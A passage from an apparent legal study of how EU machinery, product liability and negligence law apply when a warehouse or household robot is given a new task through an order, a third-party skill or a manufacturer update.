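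Lawmakers had the option of a test based on use. Under the Commission's draft, an unforeseen modification was substantial if the machine's compliance "may be affected". Geoffroy Didier, a member of the European Parliament, proposed replacing "modification" with a change of the machine's "specific application", according to Parltrack's *Amendments of Geoffroy DIDIER related to 2021/0105(COD)*. That test would have suited a robot that changes jobs much better, but it would have missed a faster motor fitted for the same job. The final text uses neither version. One member's amendment is weak evidence of what lawmakers as a whole intended, but it makes it harder to argue that a change of use alone counts as a substantial modification under the final text.

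### What the new manufacturer has to do

Under Article 18, whoever carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine and must declare on their sole responsibility that it complies. They must also follow the same assessment routes as any manufacturer. If the warehouse company made the robot safe for heavier loads by building in a camera system that keeps learning to recognise people, the company would need a notified body to assess that system.

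If the robot is part of a larger assembly of machines, the new duties cover only the machines that the modification affects. This limit does not apply to a robot that works alone, so the text does not clearly allow a company that has changed only the arms to exclude the base from those duties.

The company may also lack the original manufacturer's data, because the Regulation does not require the manufacturer to share its technical documentation with a customer who has modified the robot.

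A new assessment can cost more than the modification. VDW, the German machine-tool makers' association, describes this problem in *Anwendung des CRA auf Bestandsmaschinen / Bewertung Wesentlicher Änderungen* (2026), a position paper on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A machine that undergoes a new full conformity assessment needs protective measures that match the current state of the art. VDW adds that older machines often cannot meet newer environmental rules, so they cannot get a new CE marking. Its members want to keep modernising old machines, so they have a reason to stress these problems. Still, a company that bought its robot in 2026 and substantially modified it in 2028 would probably have to meet the Machinery Regulation's newer requirements, including those on self-evolving behaviour.

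A non-professional user who substantially modifies their own machine for their own use does not become its manufacturer. If a parent fits a stronger gripper to a household robot, nobody takes over the manufacturer's duties for the changed robot. This exemption is understandable because few families could compile technical documentation, but it applies even if children or visitors are at risk. It does not cover someone who modifies a neighbour's robot, or a childminder who modifies a robot they use for work.

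Importers and distributors become manufacturers more easily. Under Article 17, they do so if they sell a product under their own name or trademark, or modify it in a way that "might" affect its compliance. A modification can count even if the original manufacturer foresaw it and the robot needs no new scanner. A dealer who fits an unsuitable gripper before delivery may become the manufacturer, while a customer who fits the same gripper a day later may not. A company that imports a Chinese humanoid and sells it under its own brand is the manufacturer even if it changes nothing else. The stricter test is reasonable for dealers because they pass the altered robot on to customers who may not know about the change.

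### Six changes to the warehouse robot

The first change is a new gripper. Fitting one that matches the description in the instructions is a foreseen modification. Fitting one with a blade for opening boxes is a physical change that the manufacturer did not foresee, and it adds a cutting hazard. That modification is not substantial if a simple cover over the blade is enough protection, but if the robot needs a new scanner to keep people further away, the modification is substantial and the company becomes the manufacturer. The company could fairly argue that the gripper's maker had already assessed it in combination with this robot, but Article 3(16) contains no exception for that.

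ISO counts the box a robot carries as part of the robot application, whereas the Regulation's definition concerns a modification of the machine. If the motors can lift 15 kg and nothing blocks them, a company that gives the robot a heavier box has not modified the machine. The danger may still be serious. A hypothetical 80 kg robot has its centre of gravity 0.25 m behind the front edge of its base and holds a box 1 m in front of that edge. A 5 kg box uses up a quarter of the robot's resistance to tipping forward. A 15 kg box uses up three quarters, and a ramp or a hard stop could then tip the robot over.

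The result changes if the company has to alter the payload setting or disable a load limit first. It has then made a digital modification, and if the robot needs a heavier base to stay upright, the company is very likely the manufacturer. A buyer therefore faces less legal risk with a robot that has no load limit than with one that has a limit, though the original manufacturer may have broken the law by leaving the limit out.

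If a worker tells the robot to hand tools to Anna, the robot may need a new sensor that detects her hands. Who counts as the robot's manufacturer then depends on whether the spoken order is a digital modification.

Installing a skill from another company is easier to classify, because the new software changes what the robot can do. The Chinese company LimX Dynamics opened a skill store for robots on 30 November 2026. According to *逐际动力最新发布技能商城，5分钟就能教会机器人新动作* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, LimX's founder, Zhang Wei, asked a robot on stage to pass a bottle of water from a table. The robot could not do it until Zhang uploaded a grasping skill through the store. According to the article's title, a robot can be taught new movements in five minutes, which leaves little time for a risk assessment.

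A manufacturer that runs such a store foresees that buyers will install skills, but it may not have assessed each one. On the reading above, a skill is foreseen only if the manufacturer has checked it or if it stays within conditions the manufacturer has validated. Installing an unforeseen skill is often not a substantial modification, because the skill only produces new movements within the safety controller's existing limits. If the modification is substantial, the new manufacturer is the person who "carries out" the modification, normally the buyer who installs the skill and not the developer who wrote it. A developer that installs the skill remotely for a customer is less clearly just a supplier.

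Outsiders can also connect a different AI model. In September 2026, 雷峰网's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」* reported that Stanford researchers had given GPT-6 a programming interface to the control system of a Unitree G1 humanoid. If a European company did the same to a robot it owned, it could hardly deny making a digital modification.

The manufacturer can also modify the robot by sending out an update. Suppose a new AI model steers so well that the manufacturer raises the top speed from 1 to 2 m/s in the same update. With the reaction time and braking strength from the earlier example, the protective distance grows from about 1.1 m to about 2.1 m. If the robot's scanner can reliably detect people only up to 1.5 m away, the robot needs one with a longer range. The update is not a substantial modification if the manufacturer assessed it before selling the robot and allowed for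 it, perhaps by fitting a longer-range scanner.

If the manufacturer did not foresee the update when the machine entered the market, it could argue that it planned the update later, since it wrote the software. But by that reasoning, no manufacturer's update could ever be a substantial modification. The preamble refers to updates that the manufacturer foresees when the machine enters the market, though Article 3(16) gives no date. VDW observes that Article 18 has no exception for the original manufacturer, unlike the corresponding article of the Cyber Resilience Act. The manufacturer would therefore need a new conformity assessment for robots it had already sold. It should also check the update against the Cyber Resilience Act's own test. According to that Act's preamble (European Union, 2024), bundling a new feature with a security fix does not affect whether the feature is a substantial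 modification.

Moving the robot from a closed area to a shared one increases the risk if visitors can now walk up to it, but it does not modify the robot. If the company adds a scanner to protect the visitors, it modifies the robot in a way that reduces the risk. A court might treat the two steps as one change, but on a literal reading the company does not become the manufacturer.

| Change | Modification of the machine? | Not foreseen by the manufacturer? | New hazard or greater risk? | Requires a listed measure? | Substantial modification? |
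| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New gripper with a blade, not in the manual | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it needs a new scanner | Yes with a new scanner, no if a cover is enough |
| 15 kg load, settings unchanged | No | Probably | Yes | Probably, for stability | Probably not |
| 15 kg load after disabling a limit | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably, for stability | Probably |
| Handing over tools after a spoken order | Disputed | Depends on what the manufacturer allowed for | Yes | Perhaps, a sensor for hands | Uncertain, probably not |
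| Handing over tools with a third-party skill | Yes | Yes, unless the manufacturer allowed for it | Yes | Perhaps, a sensor for hands | Uncertain |
| Manufacturer's update that doubles the speed | Yes | Depends on the first risk assessment | Yes | Yes, if the scanner's range is too short | Uncertain |
| Opening the closed area to visitors | No, unless the company adds equipment | Probably | Yes | Often, a scanner | Uncertain, probably not |

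Official guidance does not yet settle the uncertain cases, and none of the guidance discussed here binds a court. IBF Solutions reports that one of the groups drafting the Commission's guide is responsible for substantial modification, but none of the four chapters approved by November 2026 covers it. The German paper, *Interpretationspapier wesentliche Veränderung von Maschinen*, includes a flow chart but accepts that no precise criteria can determine in every case whether a modification is substantial. *Transformation of machinery* (2024), from the Dutch technology industry association FME, has a newer flow chart, which deals with digital modifications separately but leaves out consumers' do-it-yourself changes.

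### When an instruction changes the danger

Under the most natural reading of Article 3(16), a company can tell its box-moving robot to start handing out tools without becoming the manufacturer. The original manufacturer has signed only for moving boxes, and nobody has to sign for the new task, although it may add more danger than a change of gripper would. An employer still has to assess the new task under workplace law, but a household does not.

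The argument for treating an instruction as a digital modification is that it does the same job as a new program. An engineer who reprograms a welding arm to stack crates has changed its software. A general-purpose robot turns a spoken sentence into a plan that has the same effect, and it would be strange if the law protected people less because the change had become easier to make. An employer would not become a manufacturer each time a worker gave the robot an order, because most orders do not require a new scanner or a heavier base.

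But the definition refers to modifying a machine, and giving it an instruction is usually a way of using it. A driver who turns the steering wheel has not modified the car. The order does not change the robot's software, and once the robot has put the tool down, nothing else about it has changed either.

This reply is weaker if the robot stores the instruction. Suppose a worker says, "Whenever someone at the packing bench asks for a tool, bring it." That order changes how the robot will behave next week, much as a new configuration file would, so a court could reasonably call it a digital modification. But the difference between a single order and a standing one has little to do with safety, since either could lead the robot to hand Anna a screwdriver.

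Small changes can also add up. A warehouse robot might begin by passing rubber mallets, go on to screwdrivers and end up passing knives, though no single order would seem to make it a different machine. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discusses a similar problem with AI agents, whose behaviour can drift beyond what the first risk assessment covered. It argues that modifying such an agent "is not a discrete event; it is a continuous process".

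The other way to deny that there is a gap is to hold the original manufacturer responsible for failing to prevent a foreseeable misuse or make it safe. On this view, the robot failed to meet the rules from the day it went on sale, so there is no need to treat anyone else as the manufacturer. But this argument covers only requests that the manufacturer could easily have predicted. It also does not require anyone to assess the new task before the robot tries it, so the dispute over what the manufacturer should have foreseen may start only after someone is hurt. Liability law would then determine what the injured person could claim.

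The two arguments can also conflict. If the manufacturer should have foreseen the tool handovers but did not, the foresight condition for a modification is literally met, because Article 3(16) depends on what the manufacturer foresaw, not what it should have foreseen. A buyer who installed a tool-handover skill could then become the manufacturer partly because the original manufacturer had been careless. Both might have duties, the original manufacturer for the robot it sold and the buyer for the robot as modified.

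Two other EU laws do address changes of purpose. Under the AI Act, changing the intended purpose for which a high-risk AI system was assessed is a substantial modification and requires a new assessment (*Update Opacity*, 2026). But under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the articles on changes of purpose do not apply to high-risk AI in machinery, and they are not among the requirements that the Commission must carry over into machinery law. The lost protection was limited, since a model that only plans tasks would rarely count as high-risk AI.

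The Cyber Resilience Act also treats a change of intended purpose as a substantial modification, as *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) points out. But that law concerns cybersecurity, so a new assessment under it would cover whether an attacker could take control of the robot, not whether the robot can safely pass someone a screwdriver.

### Ways to make someone assess a new task

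The EU could approve a robot only for a list of tasks and require it to refuse all others. Buyers and inspectors would then know exactly what the manufacturer had assessed. But the list would soon become very long. Forty kinds of object, twenty places and three ways of delivering something (to a shelf, to a bench or into a person's hand) make 2,400 combinations, which would take one engineer well over a year to assess at an hour each. Manufacturers would probably respond with broad entries such as "moving objects", and buyers and inspectors could no longer tell what had been assessed. Current AI models also do not reliably refuse tasks outside a list.

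Reassessing every new task would keep more of the robot's flexibility, because the site operator could add tasks the manufacturer never thought of. If a warehouse tried five new kinds of task a week and each assessment took four hours, the assessments would take up half of an engineer's week. That may be acceptable for a large warehouse, but a small shop would probably skip the assessment or describe each new task as an old one. A full conformity assessment for every task would be far more burdensome. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* notes that providers who substantially modify high-risk AI must complete a new assessment and wait for new certificates. Few companies would wait weeks to use a skill that takes five minutes to install.

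Another option is to add a change of intended use to the definition of substantial modification, roughly as Didier's amendment would have done. This would cover spoken orders and the move to a shared area. But it would also reward manufacturers for writing narrow manuals. If the manual mentioned only 5 kg boxes, a company that moved a 6 kg box could become the manufacturer of the whole robot, and the firm that designed it could blame the customer for almost anything.

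The AI Act is more flexible about AI that keeps learning. A provider can describe certain changes in advance and have them assessed with the original system, and *Update Opacity* notes that the Act treats these "pre-determined changes" differently from unplanned ones. A robot manufacturer can already do something similar, because a modification that it foresaw does not count as substantial. It could validate a whole class of future skills that stay within set conditions, which would cost much less than assessing each skill separately. But a manufacturer could claim in one vague sentence to have foreseen every possible skill, so the authorities would have to insist on tests for each class.

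A better amendment might keep the condition about protective measures but apply it to new uses as well as modifications. A company would then become the manufacturer if it used the robot in a way that the original manufacturer had not allowed for and that required a new scanner or a more stable base. Moving 6 kg boxes would normally not count, while moving 15 kg boxes or opening the warehouse to visitors often would. The company could avoid a manufacturer's duties by staying within the conditions the original manufacturer had validated. Manufacturers would then have a reason to validate more than the minimum, because customers would pay for it.

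This would still put a heavy burden on small companies, and some would not realise that giving a robot a spoken instruction had made them a manufacturer. It would also fail to cover dangers that no scanner or heavier base can reduce, such as medicine left within a child's reach.

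## Product liability in the EU after a robot is repurposed

Suppose the company in the warehouse example has told its robot to pass tools to people, and the robot pushes the tip of a screwdriver into Anna's palm. Even if machinery law did not require anyone to sign for that task, product liability law lets Anna claim compensation from the manufacturer for her treatment and lost wages if the robot was defective. She does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. She can claim even if she did not buy the robot, and no clause in the sales contract can take that right away.

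*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a directive from 1985. Anna must prove that she suffered damage, that the robot was defective, and that the defect caused the damage. She must also find a company that the law makes liable. The robot's change of job mainly makes it harder to establish whether the robot was defective and which company is liable, because the manufacturer declared that the robot was for moving boxes and the warehouse company ordered it to do something else.

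### Which robots the new law covers

The Directive covers products that enter the EU market, or first go into service, after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the 1985 directive covers only products from before 9 December, so neither law would have covered a robot sold that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date. Robots sold before 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules even if the accident happens years later, so two identical robots in one warehouse may come under different liability laws.

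Member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. A survey from about August by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026), but on 4 December Austria still had only a ministry's draft.

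A claimant normally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company. If Anna lived in a state that was late in implementing the Directive, the court would have to apply existing national law and interpret it in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allowed. The national laws implementing the Directive should be much alike, because states may depart from it only where it permits them to.

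### What counts as the product

The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs inside the robot or on a remote server. Lawyers had long disputed whether the old law covered software. A company that develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer, so a claimant could sue both the robot's maker and the supplier of its AI model.

A digital service can also count as part of the robot if the robot needs it for one of its functions. The European Union calls this a "related service" and gives the example of a voice assistant that lets people control products by speaking. If the warehouse robot sends spoken orders to a server and the service confuses a mallet with a knife, the error is a fault in a component of the robot, as long as the service is within the manufacturer's control. An internet connection is not a related service, but a robot that becomes dangerous when the connection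 drops may itself be defective.

In *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), an expert opinion for the German parliament, the Berlin law professor Gerhard Wagner writes that product liability does not cover a chatbot that gives grossly wrong medical advice, because information is not a product. By the same reasoning, the law would probably not cover a household robot that tells a parent the wrong dose of a medicine, but it would cover one that hands the bottle to a child.

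### Which losses the claimant can recover

Anna can claim for her injury, including medically recognised harm to her mental health, and for lost income. Whether she also gets money for pain and suffering depends on national law.

Anna's rights are narrower for damaged property. Under the Directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and they cannot claim for property they use exclusively for work. If the robot drops a 15 kg box that breaks her foot, her phone and €20,000 worth of the company's stock, she can claim for the foot, and for the phone if she also uses it privately. The old €500 threshold for property damage no longer applies. The company cannot claim for its stock under the Directive, and a self-employed electrician in the same aisle could not claim for a meter used only on jobs. The Directive also excludes damage to the defective robot itself.

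Wagner calls the results of this exclusion absurd. If a defective product causes a road accident, the owner of a private car can claim under product liability law, but the owner of a delivery van used only for business cannot. Germany probably could not have closed this gap in its own act, because the EU's Court of Justice struck down a similar extension in France. Businesses have to rely on contracts or fault-based claims instead.

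### When a repurposed robot is defective

A robot is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public is entitled to expect, rather than what Anna or the manufacturer expected. It must consider, among other things, how the manufacturer presented the robot, its reasonably foreseeable use, and its ability to keep learning or acquire new features.

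Foreseeable use covers more than the uses described in the manual. According to the preamble, it includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse caused by a lapse of concentration. A warning also cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Telling users in the manual not to have the robot pass tools would therefore not protect the manufacturer if users were likely to order it to do so and it carried out those orders dangerously.

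The warehouse company chose only the task, and the robot's software determined how to grip the screwdriver, where to point it and how fast to bring it towards Anna's hand. The manufacturer could reply that some objects, such as kitchen knives, are dangerous whoever handles them and are not defective just because they cut someone, but a knife's user controls its movement. People can reasonably expect a robot given an order like this to carry it out safely or refuse it. They can expect much less if the order is to hurt someone with the tool, although even then they might expect a refusal.

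The preamble, like that of the Machinery Regulation, refers to "lawful" behaviour when it describes foreseeable use. The manufacturer might therefore object that the company broke workplace law by never assessing the new task. This objection looks weak, because passing someone a screwdriver is lawful even if the employer should have assessed the task first.

The Directive's wording on learning is broader than "self-evolving behaviour" in machinery law because it includes acquiring new features. A robot with a frozen AI model can do that if its owner can download skills. The preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Anna still has to show that the robot lacked the safety people may expect, because learning is only one of several circumstances in the article. If the preamble applied alone,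 the manufacturer would have to pay for almost any surprising movement that injured someone.

She may find it easier to show that the robot did not meet a safety rule. If the manufacturer could have foreseen that buyers would order 15 kg loads and did nothing to prevent the danger, it probably breached Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. Wagner points out that such a breach is a defect under one article but only a reason to presume a defect under another. A manufacturer can rebut a presumption, and Wagner expects that the Court of Justice will have to resolve the contradiction.

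### Getting the evidence

Anna probably does not know which AI model the robot used or why it pointed the screwdriver at her. Once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can require the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The manufacturer may also have to compile new documents, such as a readable account of what the sensors detected before the injury. According to Covington (2025), a law firm's overview updated in August 2026, Denmark's draft act expressly allows courts to order companies to create such documents, but Finland's limits courts to existing evidence and rules out fines for companies that disobey.

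Disclosure has two weaknesses that matter when a robot is given a new job. It covers only evidence held by a party to the case. If Anna sues the manufacturer but her employer has the recording of the spoken order, she needs a national rule that lets the court obtain it from the employer. Evidence may also disappear before she sues. She has three years to sue from the time she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the liable company, but machinery law requires a self-evolving robot's data on safety decisions to be kept for only one year. The manufacturer may therefore have no data left to disclose.

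A court would probably reject a manufacturer's argument that it can withhold data it still has because machinery law reserves the data "exclusively" for the authorities. That word describes the purpose for which the manufacturer must keep the data, and the Product Liability Directive has no exception for evidence kept for another purpose.

Presumptions help Anna with what she cannot prove directly. The court must presume that the robot was defective in any of these cases:

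- The manufacturer does not disclose the evidence it has to disclose.
- Anna shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- Anna shows that an obvious malfunction caused the injury during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

A robot without a legally required logging function breaks a safety rule in this sense. But machinery law probably does not require a record of spoken orders, so the lack of one does not help Anna. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. An arm that suddenly swings into someone would be similar, but delivering a screwdriver point first is a less obvious malfunction, because the robot did roughly what the company told it to.

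The court presumes the causal link if the robot is defective and the injury is typical of that defect. If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, Anna only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The European Union lists machine learning as one source of this difficulty and does not expect claimants to explain how an AI system works internally. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which might help claimants there more than the Directive allows.

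The industry federation BDI argues in its German Lobbyregister entry (2026) that these changes upset a balanced system and invite abusive claims. It wants courts to interpret the new rules narrowly and give trade secrets more protection. The concern about secrets is understandable when the evidence is an AI model that was expensive to train, but courts can already close hearings or let the other side see only redacted documents. The argument for narrow interpretation is weaker because Anna, unlike the manufacturer, cannot test the robot.

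### How long the manufacturer stays responsible

Under the old law, manufacturers could usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. That defence no longer works for faults in software, updates or related services within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control of a robot as long as it can send updates, either itself or through another company. Most robots that take spoken tasks will receive updates, so their manufacturers may keep control for much of the robots' working lives.

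Control also affects the standard of safety, because the court considers what safety people could expect when the robot left the manufacturer's control, rather than when it was sold. If the manufacturer still controls the warehouse robot in 2031, the court may have to ask what safety people could expect in 2031, although a better competing robot would not by itself prove a defect. The Directive doesn't require anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer in control can be liable if the robot is dangerous because it lacks a necessary safety update. The manufacturer normally escapes that liability if it supplied the update and the owner didn't install it.

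The manufacturer is also liable for components that another company adds with its authorisation or consent. It does not consent merely by building an open interface, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit an addition. If several companies are liable, Anna can demand the full amount from any one of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves.

### Does the gap in machinery law carry over?

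Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a robot outside the manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, is liable as its manufacturer. Product safety law determines which modifications are substantial. If it sets no threshold, the Directive counts a modification as substantial when it changes the product's "original performance, purpose or type" in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk.

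Because the Machinery Regulation has its own threshold, the broader liability test does not apply to robots it covers. The Regulation's threshold depends on protective measures, not on purpose. A company that gives its robot a dangerous new job without crossing that threshold therefore does not become the manufacturer under either the Regulation or liability law.

There are some possible ways around this result, though none is secure:

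- The old Machinery Directive has no threshold, so the purpose test may apply to modifications made before 20 January 2027. This covers only about six weeks, and national rules on modifications could fill even that space.
- Anna could argue that the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act, which do count changes of purpose, are "relevant" safety rules too. A court would probably look instead to the law that deals with the danger that injured her.
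- A household robot that falls outside machinery law needs a threshold from somewhere else, such as the General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer products.

The purpose test might not cover a spoken order, because it requires someone to modify the product. It would also be hard to apply to a robot sold for many purposes. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, says the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic AI can be hard to discern. If the manufacturer declared the robot's purpose as "assistance in warehouses", using it to pass tools might not change that purpose.

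The Directive also creates a difficulty that machinery law does not. It defines putting into service as the first use of a product not previously placed on the market. A company that modifies its own robot and keeps using it does not seem to meet this definition, because the robot was already on the market. But the EU treats a substantially modified product as new, so a court could count its first use after the modification as putting it into service. This reading is better because the clause would otherwise rarely apply to companies that modify robots for their own use.

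The phrase "outside the manufacturer's control" is also awkward, because if the ability to send updates alone gives the manufacturer control of everything that happens to the robot, nobody can modify an updatable robot outside that control. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), avoided this by making a modifier liable if it acted without the manufacturer's consent. That seems closer to what the lawmakers wanted.

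The gap does less harm in liability law than in machinery law. Anna loses a possible defendant but can still sue the original manufacturer if the robot was defective for a foreseeable use. Under the Directive, a third party's act does not reduce her claim, so the manufacturer cannot owe her less by blaming the company that gave the order. The gap hurts her most when the new job was so unusual that the manufacturer did not have to make the robot safe for it.

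### What defendants can argue

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible while it controlled the robot. The manufacturer's own ignorance is irrelevant. Member states can exclude this defence to some extent. Covington reports that Finland's draft law does so, while nine other states, including Germany and the Netherlands, are keeping the defence.

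A manufacturer could hardly rely on the defence just because nobody had predicted what its AI model would do in a particular case. Engineers already know that such models sometimes carry out dangerous instructions, as Chang and colleagues showed with a simulated robot arm, so that weakness would be hard to call undiscoverable. Wagner knows of no case in 40 years in which a manufacturer has successfully used the defence in Germany. The defence also becomes harder to use the longer the manufacturer keeps control of the product, because knowledge keeps advancing.

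A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that the defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement. Following ISO's contact limits would not normally be enough, because ISO standards are voluntary.

A company that has become the manufacturer by modifying the robot is not liable if it proves that the defect relates to a part its modification did not affect. For example, if the warehouse company fitted a new gripper and scanner and the original brakes failed, it could escape liability. A component maker can argue that the fault lay in the robot's design or in the instructions the robot's manufacturer gave it. This defence could help an AI supplier whose customer told it to remove the model's refusals.

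Any defendant may ask the court to reduce the claim if the injured person was partly at fault. If Anna had ignored her training and grabbed the screwdriver while the arm was moving, she might receive less.

### The owner gives a new instruction

In the simplest version of the warehouse example, the company tells the robot to pass tools and changes nothing else. The robot's original manufacturer is the likely defendant. The company has probably not modified the robot, so it is not liable under the Directive, although Anna may have other claims as an employee.

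Defect is the hardest element to prove. Anna would want the manufacturer's risk assessment, its advertising, and any reports that other customers had given their robots similar orders. If these show that the manufacturer knew about handovers and addressed them only in the manual, she has a good case. If the robot's gripper plainly suited only boxes and the company had to wedge the screwdriver into it, her case is much weaker.

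Her claim would be easier to prove if the robot had been ordered to carry 15 kg, because the manufacturer would struggle to explain why the robot lifted the box at all.

If the court finds no defect, Anna gets nothing under the Directive, and machinery law gives her no second manufacturer to sue. Even if she wins, the company has to bear the damage to its stock and the cost of the interruption, or claim for them under other law.

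### Another company sells the skill

If the company instead installs a tool-handover skill from another developer, that developer can be liable for a fault in the skill, because software is a product. Whether the robot's manufacturer is also liable depends mainly on how the skill reached the robot.

| Source of the skill | Is the robot's manufacturer liable for faults in it? | Is the skill's developer liable? |
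| --- | --- | --- |
| The manufacturer's own store, which approves each skill | Yes | Yes |
| An independent website, using the robot's open interface | Probably not, unless the manufacturer consented | Yes |
| A hobbyist's free open-source project, which the owner installs | Probably not | No, if the hobbyist developed and supplied it outside commercial activity |

A manufacturer that is not liable for a skill may still be liable for the robot, because a safety controller that lets any downloaded program drive a sharp tool into a person may itself be defective. A company that offers a skill free in exchange for personal data is normally acting commercially, so it cannot use the exception for hobbyists.

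The likely defendants are therefore the developer and, if the skill came from an official store, the robot's manufacturer. The warehouse company joins them only if installing the skill was a substantial modification, for instance because the handovers required a new sensor to detect hands.

Proving which product was defective is the hardest part. The developer may say that its skill assumed a slower arm, and the manufacturer may say that the skill sent a bad command. If Anna sues both, she can ask the court to make them disclose evidence, and the presumptions ease her burden of proof. If she sues only the developer, she may not get the robot's data, and a small developer may have no money to pay her. The Directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies but does not require them to.

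A manufacturer that integrates a small company's software can waive its right to recover money from that company, so the manufacturer here may already have agreed to bear the cost of a small developer's mistakes. Even if it has, Anna can still sue either of them.

A family's right to claim under the Directive for a damaged robot can depend on where the skill that caused the damage came from. If a skill from the official store makes the robot fall downstairs and break, the family cannot claim for the robot, because a component within the manufacturer's control damaged it. If the skill came from an independent commercial website, the developer may have to pay for the robot. The warehouse company cannot claim for its robot in either case, because the robot is business property.

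### The manufacturer pushes an update

Now suppose the manufacturer sends the update that raises the robot's top speed from 1 to 2 m/s, although its scanner reliably detects people only up to 1.5 m away. The robot then hits a worker who is walking towards it. The manufacturer is the obvious defendant. Because it supplied the update, it cannot argue that the defect arose after the sale, whether or not the update was a substantial modification.

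Causation is the hardest element to prove, because the manufacturer may argue that the worker would have been hurt at the old speed too. Based on the earlier figures for braking and reaction time, that is probably wrong. If the scanner detects a person 1.5 m away walking at 1.6 m/s, the updated robot is still moving at about 0.7 m/s when they meet, which is above the 0.54 m/s contact limit for a worker's chest with a 5 kg load. At the old speed, the robot would have stopped with about 0.6 m between them. A claimant would need the manufacturer's braking data for this calculation, and if the manufacturer withheld it after a disclosure order, the court would presume that the robot was defective.

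The worker's position is therefore stronger than in the other variants, but the company still cannot use the Directive to claim for broken racking or the days the robot is idle.

An update can also bring an older robot under the new law. If the warehouse company bought its robot in November 2026 and the manufacturer sends the faster software in 2028, the 1985 directive covers the hardware. But if the update is a substantial modification, the EU treats the modified robot as entering the market or going into service when the update takes effect, so the new rules would probably apply. Even if the modification isn't substantial, a claimant could argue that the update is itself a product that reached the market in 2028.

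Whether the update is substantial also affects how long an injured person can claim compensation. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the robot reaches the market, or after 25 years if an injury takes a long time to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but a spoken order does not. If the company gives the robot a new job in year eleven, after its declared ten-year life has ended, a worker injured in that job may have no claim against the manufacturer under the Directive, even if the robot was defective when it was sold.

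## Fault, injured workers and contracts

If a court decides that the robot that injured Anna was not defective, she may still have a negligence claim, also called a fault-based claim. These claims come from national law, so the details vary between member states, but she generally has to prove that a person or company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. Such a claim suits a case in which the robot worked as its maker intended but someone gave it a job that nobody had assessed.

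The company operating the warehouse is the most obvious party to hold at fault, because it had the robot pass tools without assessing the task. An integrator that approved the handovers could also be at fault. A court can treat ISO 10218 as evidence of what a careful integrator does, so an integrator that never measured the contact forces would have to explain why.

Anna's main difficulty is proof. The disclosure orders and presumptions in the Product Liability Directive do not apply to a negligence claim, so she can rely only on national procedure. She would need to show what the managers knew about the risk, and that a proper assessment would have prevented the injury. The second point is hard to prove when an AI model chose the movement. The company can argue that it ordered a harmless handover, and that even a careful assessor would not have predicted that the robot would present the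 screwdriver point first.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a directive in September 2022 to help claimants with this kind of problem. It would have reduced the evidence they needed, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and created a presumption of causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. If Anna had shown that the company was at fault, a court might have presumed that the fault caused what the AI model did.

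In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and it formally withdrew it on 6 October 2025. The technology industry had been pushing for simpler rules, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. One committee of the European Parliament had already called the law premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. The February announcement came just after the US Vice President, JD Vance, had criticised EU regulation of AI in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

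The best argument for the withdrawal is that the new Product Liability Directive already helps people who sue manufacturers, but the directive does not help those who sue a company that merely uses AI. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that a 2024 revision would have made such companies more responsible. The withdrawal therefore matters most when a site operator gives a robot an unsuitable job.

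Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, gave the further reason that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across member states, according to Briefly's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*. This reason is less convincing, because without the directive claimants still face a different negligence law in each state. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing "legal uncertainty" and a "Wild West approach", the law firm Wiggin reports.

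### Can an injured person sue the certifier?

A certifier becomes an attractive defendant when the manufacturer has no money. The leading EU case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), concerns breast implants that Schmitt received in Germany in 2008. In 2010, the French authorities established that the manufacturer had been using industrial silicone, and Schmitt had the implants removed. The manufacturer became insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had assessed its quality system.

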